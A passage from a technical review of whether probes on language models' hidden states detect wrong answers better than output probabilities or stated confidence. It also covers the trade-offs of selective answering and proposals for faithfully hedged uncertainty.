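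Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* but objected to the test sentences. Many of the false ones came from random substitutions, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a model would be unlikely to write on its own. On 245 sentences that OPT had written, the reproduced last-layer probe had an AUROC of 0.77 but an accuracy of only 64%. Tuning the cut-off to near 0.89 raised accuracy to 73%, so a probe can also be badly calibrated on new text. With more realistic data, the researchers still struggled to get probes to generalize to the models' own answers.

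An early comparison also showed that results depend heavily on which method gets the labels. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested probes on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with three sets of factual questions. The probes were more accurate than the outputs in all six cases, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. However, on two of the three sets, the probe and the output rarely contradicted each other with confidence. Usually at least one was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration.

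The probes also learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled questions, its outputs scored 6.9 and 4.0 points higher than the probe on two of the three datasets and 1.7 points lower on the third.

The most careful case for hidden knowledge comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define a model's knowledge of a fact relative to a way of scoring answers. Take every pair of one right and one wrong answer to a question $q$, and count how often the score $S$ puts the right one higher:

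$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a)>S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs $(a, \tilde a)$ of a right answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$. A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internals gives a higher average $K$ than any score computed from its output probabilities.

They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B produced these scores:

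| Answer | Right? | Probability of the text | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

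The probe beat every output score for all three main models on every type of question. Its average $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of P(True), which was always the best output score. The gap was 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

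A general bias towards "True" can't explain this gap, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. But the result is only partly relevant to calibration, because $K$ compares candidate answers to the same question, whereas a confidence score has to separate right answers from wrong ones across *different* questions. In the example, the probe ranks every pair correctly but scores "Volvo", a correct answer, at only 0.080.

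The definition also covers every possible output score, but Gekhman and colleagues tried three, and none was fitted to graded answers, as the probe was. The practical benefit was also modest. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly by default. Picking the most probable of the 1,000 samples raised this to 22.3%, and picking the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%.

*Grad Detect* (2026) also found that a probe on the last layer's hidden states beat each of several output-based methods on TriviaQA, by 2 to 6 points. None of these results show how a probe compares with the best use of the output, which might involve correcting a score or combining several.

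### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half contained a single edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Its answers seemed to completely conceal any information it held about validity, and the study traced where that information went.

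A probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even on logical structures left out of the probe's training. But the margin between the model's YES and NO scores, which requires no training, reached 0.89. The output scores alone therefore achieved about five sixths of the probe's advantage over chance.

The written answers showed none of the difference between valid and invalid conclusions, because the model writes YES whenever the margin $m$ is above zero, and the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. As a made-up example, suppose a valid conclusion gets a margin of 3.4 and an invalid one gets 2.5. If YES and NO are the only options, the probability of YES is 0.97 for the valid conclusion and 0.92 for the invalid one, so the model writes YES both times.

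The fix is to subtract a constant $\tau$ from every margin, which is equivalent to fitting $b$ and leaving the weights unchanged. Villuri and colleagues fitted $\tau$ on 29 of the 30 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. The fitted value was about 2.93. In the invented example, the corrected margins are 0.47 and −0.43, so the answers become YES and NO. Accuracy on the real questions rose from 50% to 81%.

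The repair didn't need graded answers. Setting the cut-off at the median margin also gave 81%, and this required knowing only that half of the conclusions were valid. But the constant has to match the wording of the prompt, since it carried over only partly to other phrasings.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. It moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 82%, but changed the ranking of the conclusions much less. This resembles what Kadavath and colleagues saw with P(True), where examples in the prompt improved calibration more than ranking. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than any cut-off on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

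In larger models of the same family, the probe had little left to add:

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem too.

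Post-training did not create the offset in the 0.6B model, whose base version already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero and answered YES almost every time. This is an exception to the pattern in which post-training causes the overconfidence. The 4B base model had nearly no offset.

Comparing the margin with the probe gives a way to diagnose a model whose written answers are no better than chance:

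| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new cut-off |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | neither of these |

Real cases can mix miscalibration and concealment. The 0.6B model on the logic task was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part. Villuri and colleagues also tested it on a task where the model has to check an ant's final position after several moves on a grid. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other routes, so the model couldn't identify them from the position alone. With four to six moves, the margin reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost no signal to read. With two or three moves, they reached 0.59 and 0.70, so the probe found information that was mostly missing from the output.

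A better cut-off can't fix every failure. One prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if not. With that prompt, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, apparently because the model had mixed up what the letters stood for.

The probe's success on the logic task came partly from how plausible the conclusion sounded. Edited sentences often sound less plausible, and a probe on the same model scored 0.82 when given only the conclusion. When the edit just swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, the probe scored 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model was to some extent checking the conclusion against the premises.

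The problem gets worse when the model writes its own conclusions instead of judging given ones. Under automatic keyword grading, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness about as well as a probe of the hidden states (AUROC 0.87, against 0.86 for the probe). When two stronger language models graded the answers instead, the visible features beat the 4B model's probe by 12 to 13 points. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen in the text without a probe. A high AUROC alone is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states held more than the visible text, though these results don't rule it out.

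The logic and grid tasks are artificial, and none of the models exceeded 8 billion parameters. The finding also depends on having a single yes-or-no token to read. For free text, the closest equivalent is P(True), which Gekhman and colleagues found performed much worse than the probe in two of their models. Whether a corrected output is good enough therefore depends on the task.

### Multiple-choice questions and common myths

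*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. It used a simple probe built from 50 labelled questions. The probe subtracts the average hidden state for incorrect answers from the average for correct ones, then scores new answers by how far their hidden states point in the resulting direction.

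On three knowledge tests (ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA and MMLU), this direction did worse than the best score based on the probabilities of the answer letters, by 3.4 to 26.0 points across all 36 combinations of model and test. In 34 of the 36, it beat a different output score, the probability of each option's full text. Anyone who compared it only with that second score would have concluded that hidden states reveal more than the output.

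Fifty questions is little data to learn from, but with 200 the direction was still 8.2 to 12.8 points behind the model's output, and a logistic-regression probe did no better. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that on these tests the direction mainly reflects the choice the model has already made. The output expresses the same choice through weights trained on far more text.

TruthfulQA gave the opposite result. The direction beat the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41.3 points. TruthfulQA's questions target popular myths. Next-token prediction can make a myth probable as output, even though the model may represent the myth as false when processing it.

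The details support that reading. The direction fitted on TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to the ones fitted on the knowledge tests. A version given the answer without the question kept 96% of the accuracy and also worked on separate true and false statements without refitting. Much as Azaria and Mitchell had proposed, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that most of the advantage comes from a representation of whether the answer's text is true. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B, and they think the outputs of larger models come to match this representation. If so, hidden states are most useful for detecting myths in small models.

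### What a probe adds to everything else

A developer can use both a probe and the model's output, so a fairer question is how much a probe improves a detector that already uses the output well. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this on two kinds of cybersecurity question. For the first kind, the model had to recall the official identifier of an attack technique or software weakness, and an error meant citing an identifier that doesn't exist. The second kind was ordinary multiple choice.

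Their output-based detector combined five kinds of information: the answer, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and a group of signals such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. They trained a classifier on each kind and another to combine the results. Then they added a classifier trained on hidden states and measured the change in AUROC.

| Model | Task | Output only | Hidden states only | Both | Gain |
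|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. They were smallest on recall, where the hidden states did best on their own. The identifiers Qwen had written were enough by themselves for an AUROC of 0.98, so there was little left to improve. A better method of reading the hidden states raised the AUROC from hidden states alone on this task from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the output rose only from 0.002 to 0.004.

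On multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone did slightly better than the combined output for Qwen and clearly better for Llama. This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' results. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, since the classifiers here learned from about 1,400 questions instead of 50 or 200.

The size of the gain also depended on how much information the output-based detector used. Llama tended to explain its choice, but the detector at first received only the selected option. When Li and colleagues included the full reply, the gain from hidden states fell from 0.060 to 0.039. Removing the token probabilities and the agreement between samples made the hidden states appear to add more, but it also made the combined detector worse. Li and colleagues also cite earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, in which probes applied to new datasets had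 only a limited advantage over output scores.

Ghosh and colleagues found that part of a probe's accuracy can also come from the question alone. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested for this in models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters by probing the hidden state just before the first word of the answer. On 784 new questions, a probe for Qwen3-1.7B predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than a classifier using features of the question, such as its wording and topic.

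The probe had a much larger advantage on Llama 3.2 3B. It beat the question-based classifier by 25 points on PopQA and 21 on TriviaQA, two standard sets of trivia questions, compared with 4 and 10 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the advantage on PopQA was only 6 points for the larger Qwen3-4B. The probe wasn't mainly detecting upcoming refusals either, since about 83% of the advantage remained after Kazei excluded them. The Llama probe also kept most of its accuracy when moved between datasets without refitting, unlike the Qwen probe.

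Kazei suspects that post-training made the difference. Llama 3 went through a stage that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 describe nothing similar. The two families differ in many other ways, so this is only a hypothesis. If it is right, at least some of the uncertainty that a probe "reads out" is there because developers trained the model on its own mistakes, which would make the distinction between the two camps less clear. The study compared the probe with the question, not with Llama's output probabilities, so it doesn't show that those probabilities would have done worse.

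*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes detect anything specific to a model by trying to predict one model's mistakes from another model's hidden states. For example, a probe used Gemma's hidden states on a question to predict whether Llama would answer the same question correctly. In ordinary tests, this mostly worked about as well as using Llama's own states. This may be because models find the same questions hard. Any two of the three models tested were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions.

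Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. So hidden states seem to contain some private information about whether the model can recall a particular fact, but it accounts for a small part of what correctness probes usually detect.

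### Better ranking or only a better scale?

A probe that clearly beats stated confidence may do so because it was fitted to outcomes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast world events from news articles. Across 3,020 forecasts, a probe on its hidden states had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. But the two ranked the forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence.

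The probe's only advantage was that its scores were on a better scale, which post-hoc rescaling can often provide. When the model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. A fitted curve could correct both without access to hidden states. Because the probe was trained on graded forecasts, a fair comparison would use the same forecasts to rescale the model's stated confidence, but the comparison here used the raw numbers. On this evidence, the model's stated confidence was already about as informative as the probe's scores.

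The same study found stronger evidence in two larger models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probe also ranked their forecasts better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.78 against 0.67 and 0.69. Sarfati and colleagues then removed runs in which the model had already revealed its answer or probability while reasoning. The probe's advantage remained for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.11, but fell to 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, a difference that could be due to chance.

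They also compared a probe with the token probabilities of the whole response on competition mathematics. For Qwen3-8B without additional training, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.89 and the token probabilities 0.75. For a version trained to state calibrated confidence, the figures were 0.93 and 0.87, although rescaled stated confidence had a slightly lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). Averaging over a long solution probably dilutes doubt about the final answer, so the output measure may again have been weaker than necessary. Still, this is some of the better evidence that a probe can help after long reasoning.

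For short answers, the sensible starting point is the probability of the answer token, or P(True) if the answer is free text, with a curve fitted to some graded examples. A probe is worth training if it ranks answers better than this baseline on new questions of the kind users ask. Probes are most likely to do so for small models that repeat common myths, for recall of obscure facts, and for long solutions in which no single token contains the answer. The same test applies to methods that use a probe's estimate as a target, such as Miao and Ungar's. If P(True) ranks answers just as well, it could be the target instead.

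These results also narrow the readout failure hypothesis. On the yes-or-no and multiple-choice tasks where researchers compared a probe with a well-chosen output score, most of the usable signal had usually reached the output probabilities. Most of the signal that doesn't reach the user on these tasks is lost later, when the model turns those probabilities into words. Developers who can train a probe on hidden states can nearly always read the output probabilities too, so they have little reason not to compare the probe with an output score.

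## Does internal uncertainty separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to help?

Even the best available confidence score may be too weak to act on. In selective answering, a developer lets a model answer only when its confidence score is above some cut-off. How well this works depends on how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and rescaling the score can't improve that ranking.

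Yona and colleagues argue that current uncertainty scores rank answers too poorly to remove most errors without also discarding too many correct answers. They find that published AUROCs for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in the study by Farquhar and colleagues. The best AUROC for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Yona and colleagues call this shortfall the discrimination gap and conjecture that it may be fundamental, because models may lack the information needed to distinguish their correct answers from their errors.

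### What a cut-off costs

To measure the effect of the gap, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which leans towards 1, and scores for wrong answers from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which leans towards 0. The two distributions overlap a great deal, giving an AUROC of 0.71. They then rescaled the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would come from the ranking alone.

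With a cut-off at $t$ on the original scale, the shares of right and wrong answers that survive are

$$R(t)=1-t^{1.8},\qquad W(t)=(1-t)^{1.3}$$

To cut wrong answers from 25% of questions to 5%, the model can let through only one wrong answer in five. Setting $W(t)=0.2$ gives $t=0.71$ and $R(t)=0.46$, so the model withholds about 54% of its right answers, compared with 52% in the simulation. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them, and this share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

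The exact shape of the curves matters little at this target. Two bell curves of equal width give losses of 52% and 27% for the same two AUROCs. At an AUROC of 0.79, the average for semantic entropy, the loss is 38%. The 52% loss therefore applies to the weak end of the published range.

In another respect, the simulation understates the problem, because its 5% error rate is a share of all questions asked, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model answers 36 correctly, answers 5 incorrectly and declines 59, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Reducing the share of wrong answers among those given to 5% would mean withholding more than 90% of the right answers under either set of curves.

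Real data give a similar picture. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer 7,021 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. A small classifier on its hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.79, estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their counts imply the following trade-off:

| Cut-off | Questions answered | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Right answers withheld | Accuracy of the answers given |
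|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 38 | 0% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 30 | 4% | 66% |
| 0.50 | 64% | 16 | 21% | 76% |
| 0.60 | 53% | 10 | 31% | 81% |
| 0.70 | 43% | 6 | 40% | 87% |

Tightening the cut-off sacrifices little at first but much more later. Even the mildest cut-off did better than letting the model decide when to abstain. When Patel and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, the model chose it for 9% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest was only 64%.

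Whether it is worth losing some right answers to avoid wrong ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $C$ points and declining earns nothing. In the simulation, answering everything earns an average of $0.75-0.25C$ per question, while the strict cut-off earns $0.36-0.05C$. The strict cut-off is better once $C$ exceeds about 2. So a score with an AUROC of 0.71 is useful when a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, even though the strict cut-off withholds about half of the right answers.

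AUROC doesn't account for how serious different errors are. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses it to compare scores for selective answering because it doesn't depend on a particular cut-off or require calibrated scores. But *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical sequences of right and wrong answers and still differ in usefulness if one system's errors are more serious. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole trade-off curve, which at least lets readers find the point that suits them.

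### Errors that look like knowledge

Confident errors do the most damage to a ranking because they sit among the right answers at the top. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that many of these errors occur when a model draws on a strong learned association, just as it does when it recalls a fact. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person can only guess where she was born, but it may wrongly name Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because the two appear together so often in web text.

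They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. When a model answered wrongly, they blocked its attention to the person's name, which stops later positions in the text from drawing on the name directly, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed the error as associated if the change was larger than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Llama produced 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

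The table shows how well three scores separated right answers from each kind of error, as AUROCs.

| Score | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement between five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

All three scores detected unassociated errors well. Answer probability detected associated errors no better than chance, and the probe did only somewhat better.

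These figures help to explain why published AUROCs end up where they do. AUROC is an average over pairs of right and wrong answers, so for any one fixed score

$$\text{AUROC}=s\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{assoc}}+(1-s)\cdot\text{AUROC}_{\text{unassoc}}$$

where $s$ is the share of errors that are associated. For Llama, $s$ is 0.16, which gives an overall AUROC of 0.80 for answer probability. For the most popular people, judged by Wikipedia page views, 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated, so $s$ rises to 0.29. If the two separate AUROCs stay the same, the overall figure falls to 0.75. An ordinary-looking AUROC can therefore hide a group of errors that the score can't detect at all, and that group is larger for the subjects people are most likely to ask about.

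Cheang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with training. They fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions it had got wrong and keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. After training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

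The labelling method probably produces some of the contrast. Blocking a name tends to change the output most when the model had concentrated its probability on one answer, so the associated group is likely to contain confident errors. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge a similar circularity in their attention measurements, but point out that directly disturbing the hidden states, which played no part in the labelling, also affected associated errors and right answers similarly. Still, both models were small base models completing short sentences.

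Other confident errors occur even though the model has the right answer. *HACK* (2025) isolates cases where a model demonstrably has the right answer but, given a naturally worded prompt, produces a wrong one with high certainty. In one Mistral setting in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), about 20% of hallucinations (fluent false statements) exceeded the certainty threshold. Such errors also appeared in larger and instruction-tuned models. They are more promising targets than the Obama example because the model contains information that contradicts its answer.

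### What probes learn from one kind of question

A probe might still detect confident errors that output probabilities miss, but developers need it to work on questions they haven't graded. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested probes on four models and ten datasets, covering trivia, common-sense reasoning, mathematics and film reviews. On three of the datasets, probes for the two instruction-tuned models reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 when trained on the same kind of question, with the lowest scores, 0.83 and 0.85, on trivia.

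Orgad and colleagues then applied each probe to the other datasets. Most results were above chance, but they rarely beat the lowest token probability within the answer, a score that needs no training. The exceptions were mainly between tasks that require the same skill, such as different sets of factual questions or different tests of common-sense reasoning. They conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truthfulness instead of a universal one.

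Their transfer test was also generous, since it gave full credit to a probe that ranked answers in exactly the reverse order. That is reasonable for testing whether any related signal exists, but a user who didn't know the order had flipped would trust the wrong answers and reject the right ones.

To compare kinds of error within one task, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. Probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90. For questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time, the AUROCs were only 0.59 to 0.67. Consistent with the results of Cheang and colleagues, repeated errors were much harder to detect from the hidden states than scattered guesses.

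Servedio and colleagues objected that the falsehoods in earlier tests were implausible, so they built two harder tests. For the first, they filled sentence templates with false details to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. They then tested probes trained on the old sentences. At the best layer, accuracy fell from 83% on the old test to 74% on the new one for Llama 2-7b, and from 71% to 65% for OPT-6.7b. Many of the false sentences were more probable than the true ones, so the probes must have used something other than sentence probability.

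The second test used the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. Average accuracy was 55% to 59%, compared with 50% for guessing, and retuning the cut-off didn't help. The test was unusually demanding because it included only questions that the model answered correctly in about five of ten attempts. Since right and wrong answers came from the same questions, a probe couldn't score well just by detecting hard questions. The test is therefore a poor estimate of a probe's accuracy in ordinary use, but a good check on whether a probe can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

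The probes may also be reading the wrong token. The original method uses the hidden state at the last token of the sentence, but Orgad and colleagues found that the signal is strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about Connecticut. For Mistral on TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token to the answer raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85.

Ashuach and colleagues, whose probes read only the question, also examined where in the network a model's private information about its own mistakes appears. On factual questions that only one of two models answered correctly, a model's own hidden states had no advantage in the early layers. A reliable advantage appeared between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network and then grew with depth, which suggests that it comes from retrieving particular facts. In mathematics, there was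 no consistent advantage at any depth. In a further test that added the larger Qwen-3-32B, that model's own hidden states had an advantage on two of the three factual datasets.

This private signal is very weak in absolute terms. In that further test, the statistically significant gains on factual questions averaged only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC across layers. The published figures imply that a model's own probe reached an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on these questions. A probe that relies mostly on how hard a question looks will miss errors on questions that look easy.

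### Is there a separate signal for being wrong?

If doubt can't reveal confident errors, another part of the hidden state might. Patel and colleagues looked for such a part with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers use them because individual features are often easier to interpret than the hidden state's raw numbers.

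They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities over the four answer letters. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then made two comparisons, each of which kept one property fixed:

| Feature is more active in | than in | Classed as | Number in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncertain right answers | confident right answers | uncertainty | 700 |
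| confident wrong answers | confident right answers | incorrectness | 255 |
| both of the above groups | confident right answers | confounded | 102 |

In this study, classifiers trained on features that mark only incorrectness predicted correctness at close to chance, even though such features are what a developer would want for catching confident errors. Switching these features off one at a time changed accuracy by an average of 0.03 percentage points. The best predictors were the confounded features, which also tracked doubt. The classifier in the trade-off above used three of them and had an AUROC of 0.79, slightly below the 0.81 that output entropy achieved alone.

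Switching off 55 of the confounded features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Patel and colleagues therefore describe these features as harmful to the output. But the intervention looks bad for calibration, because an average entropy of 0.21 over four options implies an average confidence of at least 85%, and the model is right only 63% of the time.

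The failure to find a useful incorrectness signal is weaker evidence than it may seem. Only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept that label when the groups were split at the median entropy. The team tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some labels may be due to chance. A signal spread across many features would also be easy to miss when testing features one at a time. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%.

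### Could better probes find the missing signal?

Defenders of probing reply that researchers have shown only the limits of the particular probes they built. Choosing a better token made a large difference for Orgad and colleagues, and the choice of layer can matter just as much. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual sentences could tell true ones from false ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, when a sentence contained "not", they almost always labelled it true if it was false and false if it was true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of sentence. Someone who had tested only an early layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had no common representation of truth for them.

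Orgad and colleagues also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, including those where Mistral usually repeated one wrong answer but produced the right one at least once. So when a model gives a wrong answer most of the time, a probe on its hidden states can still identify the right one. At least some repeated errors are therefore detectable, although this result, like the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, doesn't guarantee a score that works across questions.

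Yona and colleagues consider the search worthwhile but doubt that it will close the gap, because closing it would require a universal representation of truth covering even the most obscure facts. Many uses don't need a representation that broad. A hospital or law firm could train a probe for its own kind of question, and Orgad and colleagues suggest doing so. Poor transfer adds work, because each probe needs its own graded answers, but the probes can still be useful.

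Associated errors are a more serious obstacle. If a model has learned a false association and nothing that contradicts it, a probe has no hidden correction to find. Cheang and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.69, which leave some room for improvement, though nobody knows how much. They recommend checking answers against outside sources instead of relying on hidden states alone.

### Does faithful uncertainty solve the problem or change it?

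Yona and colleagues propose a goal that doesn't depend on closing the gap. The model should be faithful, meaning that it hedges each claim as much as its internal confidence warrants. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a false statement with a suitable hedge doesn't count as one.

To measure internal confidence in a claim $A$, they sample the model's answer $k$ more times and count the contradictions:

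$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{\text{number of samples that contradict }A}{k}$$

The decisiveness of the reply, $\text{dec}(A)$, is the probability a reader would give to $A$ from the wording alone. Another language model estimates this probability. Faithfulness is the average of $1-|\text{dec}(A)-\text{conf}(A)|$ over the claims in the reply.

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and four of ten samples contradict it, so its confidence is 0.6. "The capital is Canberra" might convey a confidence of 0.95, for a faithfulness score of 0.65, while "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not certain" might convey 0.6 and score 1. The scores would be the same if the model had said "Sydney" with the same confidence and wording, because faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) stresses this difference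 from ordinary calibration.

This makes the goal easier to reach. A model with 60% internal confidence only has to state 60%, whether or not its answers are right 60% of the time, and developers can check that stated and internal confidence match by sampling, without an answer key. Current models still fall far short, typically scoring 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of the measure that weights every level of internal confidence equally.

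Yona and colleagues say that a score of 0.5 on this measure corresponds to wording that ignores internal confidence. This is true of a model that always sounds certain, but a model that always sounded 50% sure would score 0.75. The measure could therefore reward the uniform hedging they warn against.

In the simulation, faithful wording would give users all 75 right answers out of 100, instead of the 36 they get under the strict cut-off. The model would hedge the 59 answers that the cut-off withholds and state the other 41 plainly. About 88% of the plain answers would be right, compared with about 66% of the hedged ones. The model would still state 5 wrong answers plainly, the same number as under the cut-off.

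Hedging does not improve the ranking, so the discrimination gap remains. But users can now decide what to do with doubtful answers, which the developer previously withheld from everyone. This is an improvement for someone who can check a suggestion or use one that is 66% likely to be right. Someone who can do neither must either ignore the hedged answers, and again lose the right ones among them, or accept them along with their errors.

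The proposal does change the target for confident errors. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and leave them to be fixed by giving models more knowledge. A model that always names Chicago as Obama's birthplace would be perfectly faithful if it said so with complete certainty. A model that meets their goal would also express any miscalibration in its internal confidence. Post-training often makes this miscalibration worse, and they list preserving the original signal as an open problem.

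Faithfulness and calibration can require different numbers. For example, if a model's internal confidence is 95% on a group of questions about famous people but only 70% of its answers are right, the faithful figure is 95% and the calibrated one is 70%. The calibrated figure is more useful to anyone who has to act on the answer. Getting from 95% to 70% takes information from outside the model, such as graded answers to similar questions. Even then, lowering the confidence of the whole group doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

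## Where is the signal lost on the way to the stated confidence?

Most users see only the confidence a model states, so an internal signal helps them only if the stated confidence reflects it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. The worst failures occurred when a model spread its probability over many tokens but still stated high confidence.

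The signal is therefore lost somewhere between the answer and the rating. To find out where, researchers read hidden states with probes at successive tokens and layers, then change those states. A probe shows only that some quantity is present. If changing a hidden state changes the rating, that state has a causal role, but this doesn't show what the state represents.

### Before the rating

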